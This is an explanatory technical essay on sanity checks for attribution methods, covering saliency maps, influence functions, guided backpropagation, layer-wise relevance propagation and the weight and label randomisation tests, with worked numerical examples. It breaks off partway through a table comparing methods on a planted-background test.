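# Sanity checks for attribution and influence methods, and the limits of inspecting one case at a time

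## Attribution scores, influence scores and sanity checks

Attribution methods trace the output of a machine-learning model back to something a person can inspect. A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. Training on examples sets the constants in that arithmetic, which are called weights or parameters. A large network has billions of weights, and reading them does not explain why it labelled a particular photograph a wolf. Feature attribution scores each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, for its contribution to the output. Training-data attribution scores each training example instead. Developers use both kinds of score to debug models and find faulty data.

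Such scores can look right without depending on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared the maps that common feature-attribution methods produce for an image classifier with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image. The edge detector uses neither the classifier nor its training data, yet its output closely resembled several of the maps. Someone who expects a bird classifier to respond to the bird's outline will see the outline in either picture and may take it as confirmation.

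This also happens outside of images. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests, so some came out positive by chance. The 2025 paper collects similar cases from AI, in which several families of methods return plausible explanations for networks with random weights.

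### Feature attribution

S(x) is the score that a model gives to one class, say "wolf", on an input x with d parts. A feature-attribution method takes the model and the input and returns d numbers, one for each part. The numbers form a saliency map when drawn over an image.

The simplest method is the gradient, ∂S/∂x, which measures how fast the class score changes with each pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) motivates it with a linear model, S(x) = w·x + b, where the size of each coefficient in w shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the gradient gives that function's coefficients. Backpropagation computes them all in one backward pass through the network, applying the chain rule from the output back to the input.

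Gradient × input multiplies the derivative of the score S with respect to each pixel by the pixel's value, giving xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. In a linear model without a constant term, these products add up exactly to the score. A pixel with value zero gets zero whatever the weights are.

Both methods depend on the slope at a single point, and the slope can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is the standard unit that passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. As x goes from 0 to 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, but it levels off at x = 1. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, and the only input there is gets no credit for the change. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline b, often a black image,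 to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

In the toy network, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the integral is ½. The attribution is therefore 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole change in output. In general, the attributions add up to S(x) − S(b), a property called completeness.

Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at every ReLU that was off when the network processed the image. Guided backpropagation also blocks it wherever the signal coming back is negative, so what reaches the pixels is no longer the gradient of the score. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the result cannot show evidence against a class. The method comes from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), which recommended it over an earlier technique partly because of how the pictures looked,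 citing its "cleaner visualizations".

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method of the same name that uses the last convolutional layer of an image network. Each channel k in that layer holds a small grid of activations Aᵏ, which is roughly a map of where some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each channel's grid to get a weight αₖ, then computes ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ). Enlarged to the size of the image, the result is a coarse heatmap of the regions that raised the score. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this heatmap pixel by pixel with the guided-backpropagation map to get a sharper one.

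Nothing in the problem singles out one of these formulas as correct. Wang and colleagues put the reason in terms of counting: there are d unknown scores and only one output for them to explain, so infinitely many answers fit. Sundararajan and colleagues show how reasonable rules can still part ways. Take a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with both inputs at 0 in the baseline and at 1 and 3 in the case to explain. Integrated gradients credits the whole change to the input that is 1. A rival method, borrowed from the economics of cost-sharing, gives each input half, and they call the preference between the two "somewhat subjective". Real models show the same thing. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5. (Rank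 correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how alike two orderings are.)

### Training-data attribution and the influence function

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) defines a data-attribution method as a function that takes a test input (the query) and a training set and returns one score per training example. The direct way to get a score is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting one example, training again, and measuring how the output on the query changes. Scoring a million examples this way takes a million training runs.

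Influence functions estimate the change without retraining. Statisticians developed them for linear regression, where a single outlier can drag the fitted line anywhere, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. The basic formula gives the influence of a training example z on a query z′:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

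L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is on one example, and training looks for the weights that minimize the total loss over the training set. ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the weights (not the pixels, as in a saliency map), so it records how strongly and in which direction z pulls on each weight. At the end of training, the pulls of all the examples cancel. H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the total training loss. It describes the loss's curvature, or how strongly the data as a whole resist a change in the weights. Multiplying ∇L(z) by H⁻¹ estimates how far the weights would move if z were removed, and multiplying the result by ∇L(z′) converts that movement into a change in the query's loss. The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum with upward curvature in every direction, a condition deep networks seldom satisfy.

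Suppose a model is a single number θ, fitted to the training data 1, 2 and 9 with loss ½(θ − x)² on each point x. The best fit is the mean, 4. Without the 9 it is 1.5, so removing the 9 changes θ by −2.5. The influence estimate divides the gradient at the 9 by the curvature H of the total loss. The gradient is 4 − 9 = −5, and each of the three points adds 1 to the curvature, so H = 3 and the estimate is −5/3 ≈ −1.67. The estimate has the right sign but is a third too small in magnitude.

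The estimate falls short because H still includes the point being removed. Without the 9, only two points remain, so the curvature drops to 2, and −5/2 gives the exact change of −2.5. The error also shows up if we give the 9 a weight w and lower w from 1 to 0. The fit is then (3 + 9w)/(2 + w), and its slope with respect to w rises from 1.67 at w = 1 to 3.75 at w = 0. The influence function uses the slope at w = 1 for the whole change.

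In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) use this observation to correct the estimate for a broad class of simple models. They divide it by 1 minus the example's leverage, which here is the share of the curvature that the example supplies. The leverage of the 9 is 1/3, and −1.67 divided by 2/3 gives −2.5, which matches the true change exactly because the loss is quadratic. With a thousand data points instead of three, the leverage would be 1/1000 and the correction would be negligible. The correction matters when a model has about as many parameters as training examples or more, because one example can then supply much of the curvature in some direction.

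So far the example has covered the effect on the fit. An influence score also requires a query, and different queries can give different scores, as these figures for removing the 9 show.

| Query | Loss with the 9 | Loss without it | True change | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 1.13 | −6.88 | −6.67 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.13 | +0.63 | −1.67 |
| 10 | 18.00 | 36.13 | +18.13 | +10.00 |

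The 9 hurts the model on the query 0 and helps it on the query 10. On the query 3, the estimate has the wrong sign because the formula uses only the initial slope of the loss. Removing the 9 moves the fit from 4 to 1.5, passing 3 on the way, so the loss first falls and then rises above its starting value.

The sign convention varies between papers, and mixing conventions reverses the meaning of a ranking. In the formula above, a positive score predicts that removing the example would raise the query's loss, so the example was helpful. Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front because they compute the effect of giving an example slightly more weight. For them, and for Zhu and Cangelosi, a positive score marks a harmful example. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, use positive scores for helpful examples, which they call proponents, and negative scores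 for harmful ones, which they call opponents. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) also flips Koh and Liang's sign, but measures the loss against the model's own prediction on the query, so a positive score marks an example that makes the model more confident in that prediction, even when it is wrong. Koh and Liang also average the loss over the training set, whereas the formula above sums it. Averaging multiplies every score by the number of training examples but does not change their order.

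### Sanity checks

A sanity check tests a condition that a method must meet to be fit for a stated use. Adebayo and colleagues reason from invariances, which are changes to the model or data that don't affect a method's output. A method is unfit for a use if it is invariant to something the use requires it to be sensitive to. A developer who wants to know why a classifier fails needs a map that depends on the classifier's weights, so a map that stays the same when those weights are randomised is no help. Someone looking for wrong labels needs scores that depend on the labels. In a medical example from Adebayo and colleagues, if randomly shuffling the diagnoses in the training data doesn't change the map for a CT scan, the map explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

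"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses two tests. The parameter randomisation test compares a trained model's explanations with those of the same architecture after some or all of its weights have been replaced by random ones. The label randomisation test compares explanations of a model trained on true labels with those of a model trained on shuffled labels. In the paper's experiments, gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests, while guided backpropagation maps barely changed when the weights were randomised.

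Failing a sanity check counts against using a method for a particular purpose, but the method may serve another purpose well. An edge detector fails any test of dependence on a model and is still good at finding edges. Passing is only weak evidence that a method explains a model, and Sarpong and Commey call the two randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. For example, a program that scrambled a network's weights into a pattern of coloured dots would produce a new picture for every new set of weights, but the picture would explain nothing. A check is also uninformative if the method cannot fail it. Sundararajan and colleagues describe completeness as a sanity check, but integrated gradients satisfies it by construction for random and trained networks alike, so it cannot reveal whether an explanation reflects anything the model learned.

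### Faithfulness, plausibility and the reach of a single explanation

The edge detector lacks faithfulness, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. The paper distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was correct. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a persuasive explanation that does not match how the model arrived at it.

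They conclude that human ratings of explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Nor do explanations have to be faithful to help users perform better. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when it highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights don't show which words mattered to the model.

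Judging an influence score by whether its top-ranked training examples resemble the query is the same mistake, because resemblance is a property of the data that anyone can compute without a model. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and found that many training 7s made it worse at recognising a particular 7. A search for similar images would have counted some of those 7s as helpful.

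Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a determined critic will always find an input where the two differ. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is on a given task or in a given neighbourhood of inputs. Their objection applies only partly to the randomisation tests, which are designed to detect explanations that barely depend on the model, not small errors.

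Explaining one output does not establish how a model behaves in general. Wang and colleagues mention a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. If a saliency map highlights the snow in one photograph, and the map is faithful, it is evidence about the classifier's output for that photograph. Whether the classifier generally relies on snow depends on how it treats other wolves, and huskies in snow, and a gradient that approximates the model near a single image does not settle that. The three-number example has the same limit, since "the 9 is a bad example" is true for the query 0 and false for the query 10. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this type of error as a distinct failure, a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made from it. More precise measurement does not fix the mismatch, because even an exact influence score for one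 query applies only to that query.

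## Randomising a model's weights

The parameter randomisation test replaces a network's weights with random numbers and checks whether an explanation of what the network learned changes. It should change, because everything the network learned in training is stored in its weights. The test requires neither retraining nor knowledge of the correct explanation.

### How the test works

The tester computes a saliency map for one image and one class on the trained network, replaces weights with random values, computes the map again, and measures how similar the two maps are.

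Adebayo and colleagues ran three versions of the test. Full randomisation replaces every weight. Cascading randomisation starts with the top layer, which outputs the class scores, and works down towards the pixels until every weight is randomised. After each step, the researchers compared the new map with the original. Single-layer randomisation replaces the weights in one layer and leaves the others as trained.

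The cascade shows how much of the network can be randomised before a map changes. The top layer matters most because it turns the network's internal features into separate scores for "wolf" and "husky". If a map stays the same when that layer is randomised, it cannot explain why the network chose one over the other. The single-layer version is useful for testing the lower layers, because the cascade randomises every layer above them first.

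For ImageNet photographs, Adebayo and colleagues used a trained Inception v3 classifier, which they randomised in 17 blocks. They also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothes (Fashion MNIST). They drew the random weights from a truncated normal distribution. A uniform distribution gave the same results.

The researchers compared maps with four measures. Two are rank correlations of the pixels' scores. One uses the raw scores, and the other uses their absolute values, which discards the difference between evidence for and against the class. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two pictures window by window for shared structure. The fourth uses histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the direction of the outlines in each small cell of a picture. (These gradients are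 changes in brightness across the picture, not the model's gradients.) SSIM and HOG suit natural photographs, so the researchers used them only on ImageNet.

To see what a low value looks like, they compared real maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise, and all four measures came out within 0.005 of zero. Noise is an easy comparison, though, because two maps that both trace the outline of the same bird will score well above zero even if they have nothing else in common.

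### Which maps changed

Randomising the weights changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM showed no change on any architecture or dataset, however much of the network was random. For example, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones, and its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with entirely random weights.

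Integrated gradients and gradient × input fell in between. In the main example, a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape was still visible in their maps after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomised. The rank correlation of absolute values stayed high, as did SSIM and HOG similarity. But the rank correlation of signed values dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, and on Inception v3 its curve coincided with the plain gradient's. A person comparing the heatmaps would see the bird in both and miss that the signs had scrambled, so pixels that had counted for the class might now count against it.

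The choice of measure affects Grad-CAM too. Adebayo and colleagues list it among the methods that pass, yet its SSIM scores on Inception v3 stayed among the highest, close to those of the two guided methods. This may be an artefact of resolution. A Grad-CAM heatmap is a small grid enlarged to the size of the photograph, so it is nearly flat inside the five-pixel windows that SSIM compares, and two nearly flat windows look alike.

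Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) corrected the result for the guided methods in *When Explanations Lie*. They repeated the test and confirmed a bug in the original code, which had kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical even when the early layers were random. In their runs, the guided backpropagation map still did not change when they randomised the last layer. The original finding therefore holds only for the later layers, and the map does depend on the early ones. The X-ray comparison also randomised the early layers, so the bug may have affected it.

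### Why gradient × input keeps its shape

A linear model with three pixels can reproduce the split between signs and absolute values. Let the input be (10, 1, 0.1), the trained weights (1, 2, −0.5) and the random weights (−0.5, 1, 2). The gradient of a linear model is its weights, and gradient × input multiplies each weight by its pixel. The last two columns list the pixels from highest score to lowest.

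| Map | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Order with signs | Order by absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, trained | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 2, 1, 3 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Gradient, random | −0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Gradient × input, trained | 10 | 2 | −0.05 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Gradient × input, random | −5 | 1 | 0.2 | 2, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 3 |

Spearman's rank correlation for n items is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the number of places each item moves. For three pixels, this is 1 − Σd²/4. When gradient × input values are ranked with their signs, pixel 1 drops two places and the other two pixels each rise by one, so Σd² = 6 and the correlation is −0.5. When they are ranked by absolute value, no pixel moves and the correlation is 1. The gradient's correlation is −0.5 whether its values are ranked with their signs or by absolute value.

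The order by absolute value stays the same because the pixels vary more than the weights they are multiplied by. Each pixel is ten times as bright as the next, while the largest weight is only four times the smallest in absolute value. Any weights whose absolute values differ by less than a factor of ten would give the same order.

Integrated gradients has the same weakness, since with a black baseline it gives exactly gradient × input on a linear model. (Adebayo and colleagues give half that value because of an error in the integral, but this does not affect any ranking.) To test whether the effect holds for real photographs, they multiplied ImageNet images pixel by pixel with pairs of random vectors standing in for gradients and compared the two products. The image dominated even when the random vectors differed drastically. The effect is clearest on MNIST, where background pixels are exactly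 zero and so always score zero, which leaves the digit standing out in every map.

This explains why the picture looks similar after the weights are randomised, but it does not make the scores meaningless. A developer who uses the signs of the scores, or their sum over a region, is using numbers that did change with the weights.

### How untrained networks find edges

Convolution can produce a picture of an object's outline without any multiplication by the input. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a network that has a single 3 × 3 filter w. The network slides the filter over a greyscale image, applies ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

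∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ, with k and l running from −1 to 1,

where a is 1 at positions where the ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. The brightness of the pixel does not appear in the formula. Only the on–off pattern of the nine positions around it matters. In an evenly lit patch of sky all nine are on or all nine are off, so every pixel there gets the same gradient, either the sum of the filter's weights or zero. Where the sky meets a wing, some positions are on and others off, and the gradient takes a different value. The boundary becomes visible for almost any filter, learned or random.

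Adebayo and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that something similar happens in networks with many layers. Their comparison with the edge detector is consistent with this. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps closest to the edge detector's output, as measured by SSIM, and were also the least sensitive to randomisation. When they blanked out everything in a photograph except the edges and computed the maps again, the guided methods produced much the same maps as before.

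A classifier may use edges, so an attribution map that looks like an edge detector's output is not necessarily wrong. The resemblance is a problem for guided backpropagation only because its map barely depends on what the later layers do with those edges.

### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) worked out in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation in a random network computes the input image, or at least part of it.

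The argument depends on the one step that guided backpropagation adds to the ordinary gradient, which is to drop negative signals on the way back. Suppose a patch of the image has two pixels, with values (1, 0). A layer has sixteen filters of length 1, two in each of eight evenly spaced directions. In each pair, one filter has a weight of +1 in the next layer and the other has −1. The six filters that point towards the patch, at 0°, 45° and −45°, switch on.

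The ordinary gradient adds up these six filters, each multiplied by its weight in the next layer. The +1 and −1 in every pair cancel, and the total is (0, 0). Guided backpropagation discards the three filters with weight −1 and adds up the other three:

(1, 0) + (0.71, 0.71) + (0.71, −0.71) = (2.41, 0).

The result points in exactly the same direction as the patch. A patch of (0, 1) would have given (0, 2.41). The filters are untrained, and the result does not depend on any class.

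With random filters the cancellation is imperfect, so the ordinary gradient leaves only noise. The guided map approaches the patch only when there are enough filters for their components perpendicular to the patch to average out. Nie and colleagues prove both results for a network with one convolutional layer and normally distributed weights. They estimate that the number of filters needed is roughly proportional to the number of values in a filter. For 3 × 3 × 3 filters, at most on the order of a thousand filters would bring the error below 0.1.

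Small filters are part of the reason guided backpropagation can return a recognisable image from a network with random weights. It returned a recognisable cat from a random convolutional network with 256 filters, but only noise from a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, each connected to the whole image. Even on a much smaller image, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units did worse than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

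The same analysis covers DeconvNet, an older technique that drops negative signals during the backward pass but ignores which ReLUs were active. In the simple random network, it produces noise. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small window, mostly restores the information about which filters responded, so the cat is visible again in the output.

A trained network is harder to analyse. Its first-layer filters respond mainly to edges, so smooth patches do not activate them and are missing from the recovered image. Nie and colleagues therefore call the recovery partial. To explain why the map does not depend on the class, they compare two neurons in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, a widely used image classifier. The two neurons have nearly identical histograms of incoming weights, and Nie and colleagues infer that propagating back from either neuron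 to the pixels produces nearly the same image. This does not follow, because two neurons can have the same collection of weights attached to quite different inputs.

Their experiments on the trained VGG-16 are stronger evidence than this step. Over 10,000 ImageNet images, switching from one randomly chosen class to another changed the gradient map far more than the guided map. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided map hardly changed. In a further experiment, they mixed trained and random layers. When the convolutional layers were trained, the guided map was almost the same whether the fully connected layers above them were trained or random. Randomising only the first convolutional layer blurred the map, while randomising only a late one left it clean. This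 agrees with the corrected version of the randomisation result, in which the map depends on the early layers and not on the later ones.

### Products of non-negative matrices

A second group of methods fails for a different reason. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share again, down to the pixels. In a popular variant, the z⁺ rule, a neuron i passes its relevance only to inputs that pushed it up, in proportion to how much they did so. The fraction that goes to input j is

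[wᵢⱼhⱼ]⁺ / Σₖ [wᵢₖhₖ]⁺,

where h is the activation of an input, w is the weight on it, and [·]⁺ turns negative numbers into zero. Each layer therefore multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and the whole map is a product of such matrices applied to the score at the top.

Suppose a network has two neurons in every layer and splits relevance in the same proportions at each layer. The first neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below it and 30% to the second. The second neuron passes 40% and 60%. If all the relevance starts on the first neuron, the split one layer down is (0.7, 0.3). If it all starts on the second, the split is (0.4, 0.6). Another layer down, the splits are (0.61, 0.39) and (0.52, 0.48). After five layers they are (0.572, 0.428) and (0.570, 0.430), so the map barely depends on where the relevance started.

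Sixt and colleagues prove that this happens in general. A product of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-one matrix, provided that the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. A rank-one matrix has the form cγᵀ, so multiplying it by any vector v gives c(γᵀv), the fixed direction c times a number. Normalising the saliency map for display removes the size of that number, but a negative sign still flips the colours. The later layers affect only v, so the map no longer depends on them, apart from the possible colour flip.

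Negative entries prevent the collapse. If the second neuron above passes −40% to the first neuron below instead of 40%, the two starting points lead to directions that are still 89° apart after five layers. The ordinary gradient multiplies by the network's own weights, which include both positive and negative values.

Real networks have a limited number of layers, so it matters how fast the product converges. To measure this, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a high layer with random vectors and ran each method down to the first layer. They then computed the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. They used 200 images each on VGG-16, ResNet-50 (a deeper network with shortcut connections) and a small six-layer network. Of the methods that alter the backward pass, all but two reached a similarity of at least 0.99. For the z⁺ rule, the median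 similarity was within a millionth of 1 even on the six-layer network.

As expected, when Sixt and colleagues computed maps for a random class instead of the true one, the converging methods gave almost the same map (SSIM very close to 1), while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Randomising the weights from the top down split the methods into the same two groups.

| Method | Do later layers affect the map? | Basis |
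|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation, LRP with the z⁺ rule | Hardly | Theorem and measurement |
| PatternNet | Hardly | Mathematical argument and measurement |
| PatternAttribution, LRP with a small negative part (α = 2, β = 1) | Hardly | Measurement |
| Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, RectGrad | Hardly | Measurement, and the image-recovery account |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | Measurement |
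| LRP with the basic z rule | Yes | Equals gradient × input in ReLU networks |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM | Yes | They use the true gradient |
| Occlusion, LIME, SHAP | Yes | They use only the model's inputs and outputs |

A "Yes" in the table means only that a method avoids this particular collapse. Integrated gradients has a "Yes", but its heatmap can still keep its shape because the input dominates.

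DeepLIFT gives the best evidence that signs are the cause. It compares each activation with its value on a reference input and tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but lets each affect the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction and changed nothing else, DeepLIFT also converged, as the theorem predicts.

Several attempted repairs change the method only at the top of the network. One uses the basic z rule for the fully connected layers and keeps a converging rule for the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, randomisation only makes its maps stronger in some regions and weaker in others, and the fine detail stays the same. On ResNet-50, the repair does not prevent the convergence. Another repair subtracts the map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen one. This brings out the small difference between two nearly identical maps but leaves the convergence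 unchanged.

Sixt and colleagues also suggest why so few people had noticed the problem. Most test photographs contain a single object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object, and people can easily blame the network when a map looks odd. They accept that the problem may not matter for some uses. In brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, fine local detail may be all a doctor needs, because the disease affects the whole brain and the scan contains no competing evidence.

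The image-recovery theory covers guided backpropagation but not LRP, and the matrix theory covers LRP but not guided backpropagation, yet the two methods produce very similar maps. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, propose a single explanation. They show that guided backpropagation, RectGrad, deep Taylor decomposition and z⁺ LRP all drop terms during the backward pass in a way that brings the signal closer to the layer's own activations. For a random network with one hidden layer and enough filters, they prove that any such rule approximately returns the input. Their proof assumes only that the weights average zero and favour no direction, whereas Nie and colleagues assumed a normal distribution.

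Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps show the input information that the network uses, and that reading them as importance scores is a mistake. This makes the maps' insensitivity to random weights less puzzling, but no more useful to a developer who wants to know what went wrong in the later layers.

### Object detectors

The original experiments used image classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) repeated them on object detectors, which find objects in a picture and draw a box around each. A map for a detector can explain either an object's label or one coordinate of its box. They tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. The detectors were Faster R-CNN, SSD and the more recent EfficientDet-D0.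 They randomised the weights from the last layers down and used 15 images.

They scored the maps by eye on six criteria, such as whether a randomised detector's map looked like an edge detector's output or showed artefacts. EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 with every method and SSD scored 5. Faster R-CNN scored 5 with integrated gradients but only 1 with guided backpropagation, where a checkerboard pattern covered the map. The pattern shifted as the weights changed but remained a checkerboard, so SSIM stayed high.

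Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the explanation method. Their explanation for one of the scores weakens this conclusion. Guided backpropagation passed on EfficientDet-D0 because it was computing the gradient. The two methods differ only at ReLUs, and that detector has none.

The paper's verdicts are also inconsistent. Its results section passes every method on the weight test for all three detectors because the maps changed to some degree. Its conclusion calls SSD's maps insensitive to the weights and passes only EfficientDet-D0. Both readings are possible because the study never defined how much change counts as a pass. It used 15 images and scored the maps by eye, so it is better evidence that results do not transfer between architectures than that any of these detectors is easier to explain.

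### Transformers and other recent methods

Most current vision and language models are transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each as a vector, called a token. In its attention layers, each token takes in a weighted average of the others. After a few layers, every token contains information from many patches, which makes it hard to trace a score back to one place in the image.

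*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) avoids the problem by changing the architecture. Its Hindered Transformer keeps the image patches separate, so the score for a class is an exact sum of contributions from individual patches. Those contributions form the saliency map. This lowers accuracy, with the larger version classifying 75.0% of ImageNet test images correctly, against 83.6% for a comparable standard transformer.

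They ran the cascading test on this model. Both the rank correlation of absolute values and the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the original map and the randomised ones fell below 0.5. Most of the drop came at the first step, which randomised the final classifier, and both measures then levelled off. Jeanneret and colleagues take this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the test can't establish that. The method computes each patch's score by applying the final classifier to that patch's contribution, so randomising the classifier was almost certain to change the map. The result does show that the method doesn't share the failure of guided backpropagation and z⁺ LRP, whose maps would have stayed largely the same after that step.

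Attention rollout, a common alternative for transformers, multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each patch feeds into the final token. By the reasoning above, it should do badly on the randomisation test. The calculation doesn't use the final classifier, so the map is the same for every class and randomising the classifier cannot change it. Attention weights are also never negative, so in a deep enough stack their product should approach rank one, as the product of the z⁺ matrices does. The map would then become insensitive to the later attention layers too.

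New gradient methods can inherit the problems of older ones through their formulas. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) computes attributions for wavelet coefficients, which describe an image, a sound or a 3D scan as a sum of small patterns at different positions and scales. Its basic map is the gradient of the class score with respect to these coefficients. This equals the pixel gradient multiplied by a fixed matrix, so it should respond to random weights as the pixel gradient does. A second version adapts integrated gradients and multiplies by the coefficients. In a typical photograph a few coefficients, mostly at edges, are far larger than the rest, as pixel 1 was in the three-pixel example, so the absolute values of this second map may keep tracing the edges whatever the weights are.

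The same reasoning suggests what to expect from language models. Most of them use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, so guided backpropagation in its original form gives the same result as the gradient, as it did on EfficientDet-D0. Gradient × input scores each word or word fragment by multiplying each component of its input vector by the corresponding gradient and summing the products. The input can therefore determine the ranking only to the extent that some vectors are much longer than others. If the vectors have similar lengths, randomising the weights should scramble both the signs of the scores and their ranking by absolute value.

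## Randomising the labels and planting a known answer

A saliency map can pass the parameter randomisation test just by reflecting that a network was trained. Any training leaves traces, such as early filters that respond to edges, and a map could depend on those traces without depending on what the network learned about wolves and huskies. The label randomisation test therefore compares a network trained on the true labels with one trained on randomised labels, which have no real relationship to the images.

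### Shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of a training set, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it gave the assigned label for more than 95% of the training images. Because the shuffled labels had nothing to do with the images, the network could only memorise them, and it did no better than chance on new images. They also trained a network with the same architecture on the true labels, computed maps from both networks for the same test images, and compared the maps using the same rank correlations as in the weight test. They did this for a convolutional network and a fully connected one, on MNIST and Fashion MNIST.

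The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's maps became more disconnected. With gradient × input and integrated gradients, many of the signs changed but the digit stayed clearly visible, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake the memorising network's maps for legitimate ones.

The guided backpropagation map, which had barely changed when the later layers' weights were randomised, changed visibly in the label test. That fits the corrected result of the weight test, since two networks trained on different labels also differ in their early layers. But the new map still assigned positive relevance to most of the digit, so it would look plausible to anyone who saw only that map.

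The label test requires an extra training run, and its result needs a baseline. Two networks trained on the true labels from different starting weights would also produce somewhat different maps, so only the change beyond that difference is due to the labels.

Neither randomisation test provides a correct answer to compare a map with, so a map could pass both and still be wrong. Researchers can check whether a map is correct only by building a task in which they know what the network uses.

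### Planted backgrounds and other bugs

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "the truth": which features are responsible for the label in the data, and which features influence the model's output, whether or not the model learned the right relationship. An experimenter who plants a feature controls the first directly, but controls the second only if the network learns to use that feature.

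Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, cut birds and dogs out of photographs, pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, and trained a small convolutional network to tell the two animals apart. The network had clearly learned the planted backgrounds, because it still gave the matching label 97% of the time when shown skies and bamboo with no animals in them.

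They then used SSIM, the picture-similarity index from the weight test, to compare the maps for 190 pictures with two versions of the right answer. The first version is a mask that gives all the importance to the background and none to the animal. The second multiplies that mask by the map the same method produces for the empty background. These are the scores for seven of the fifteen methods.

| Method | Similarity to the plain mask | Similarity to the weighted mask |
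|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
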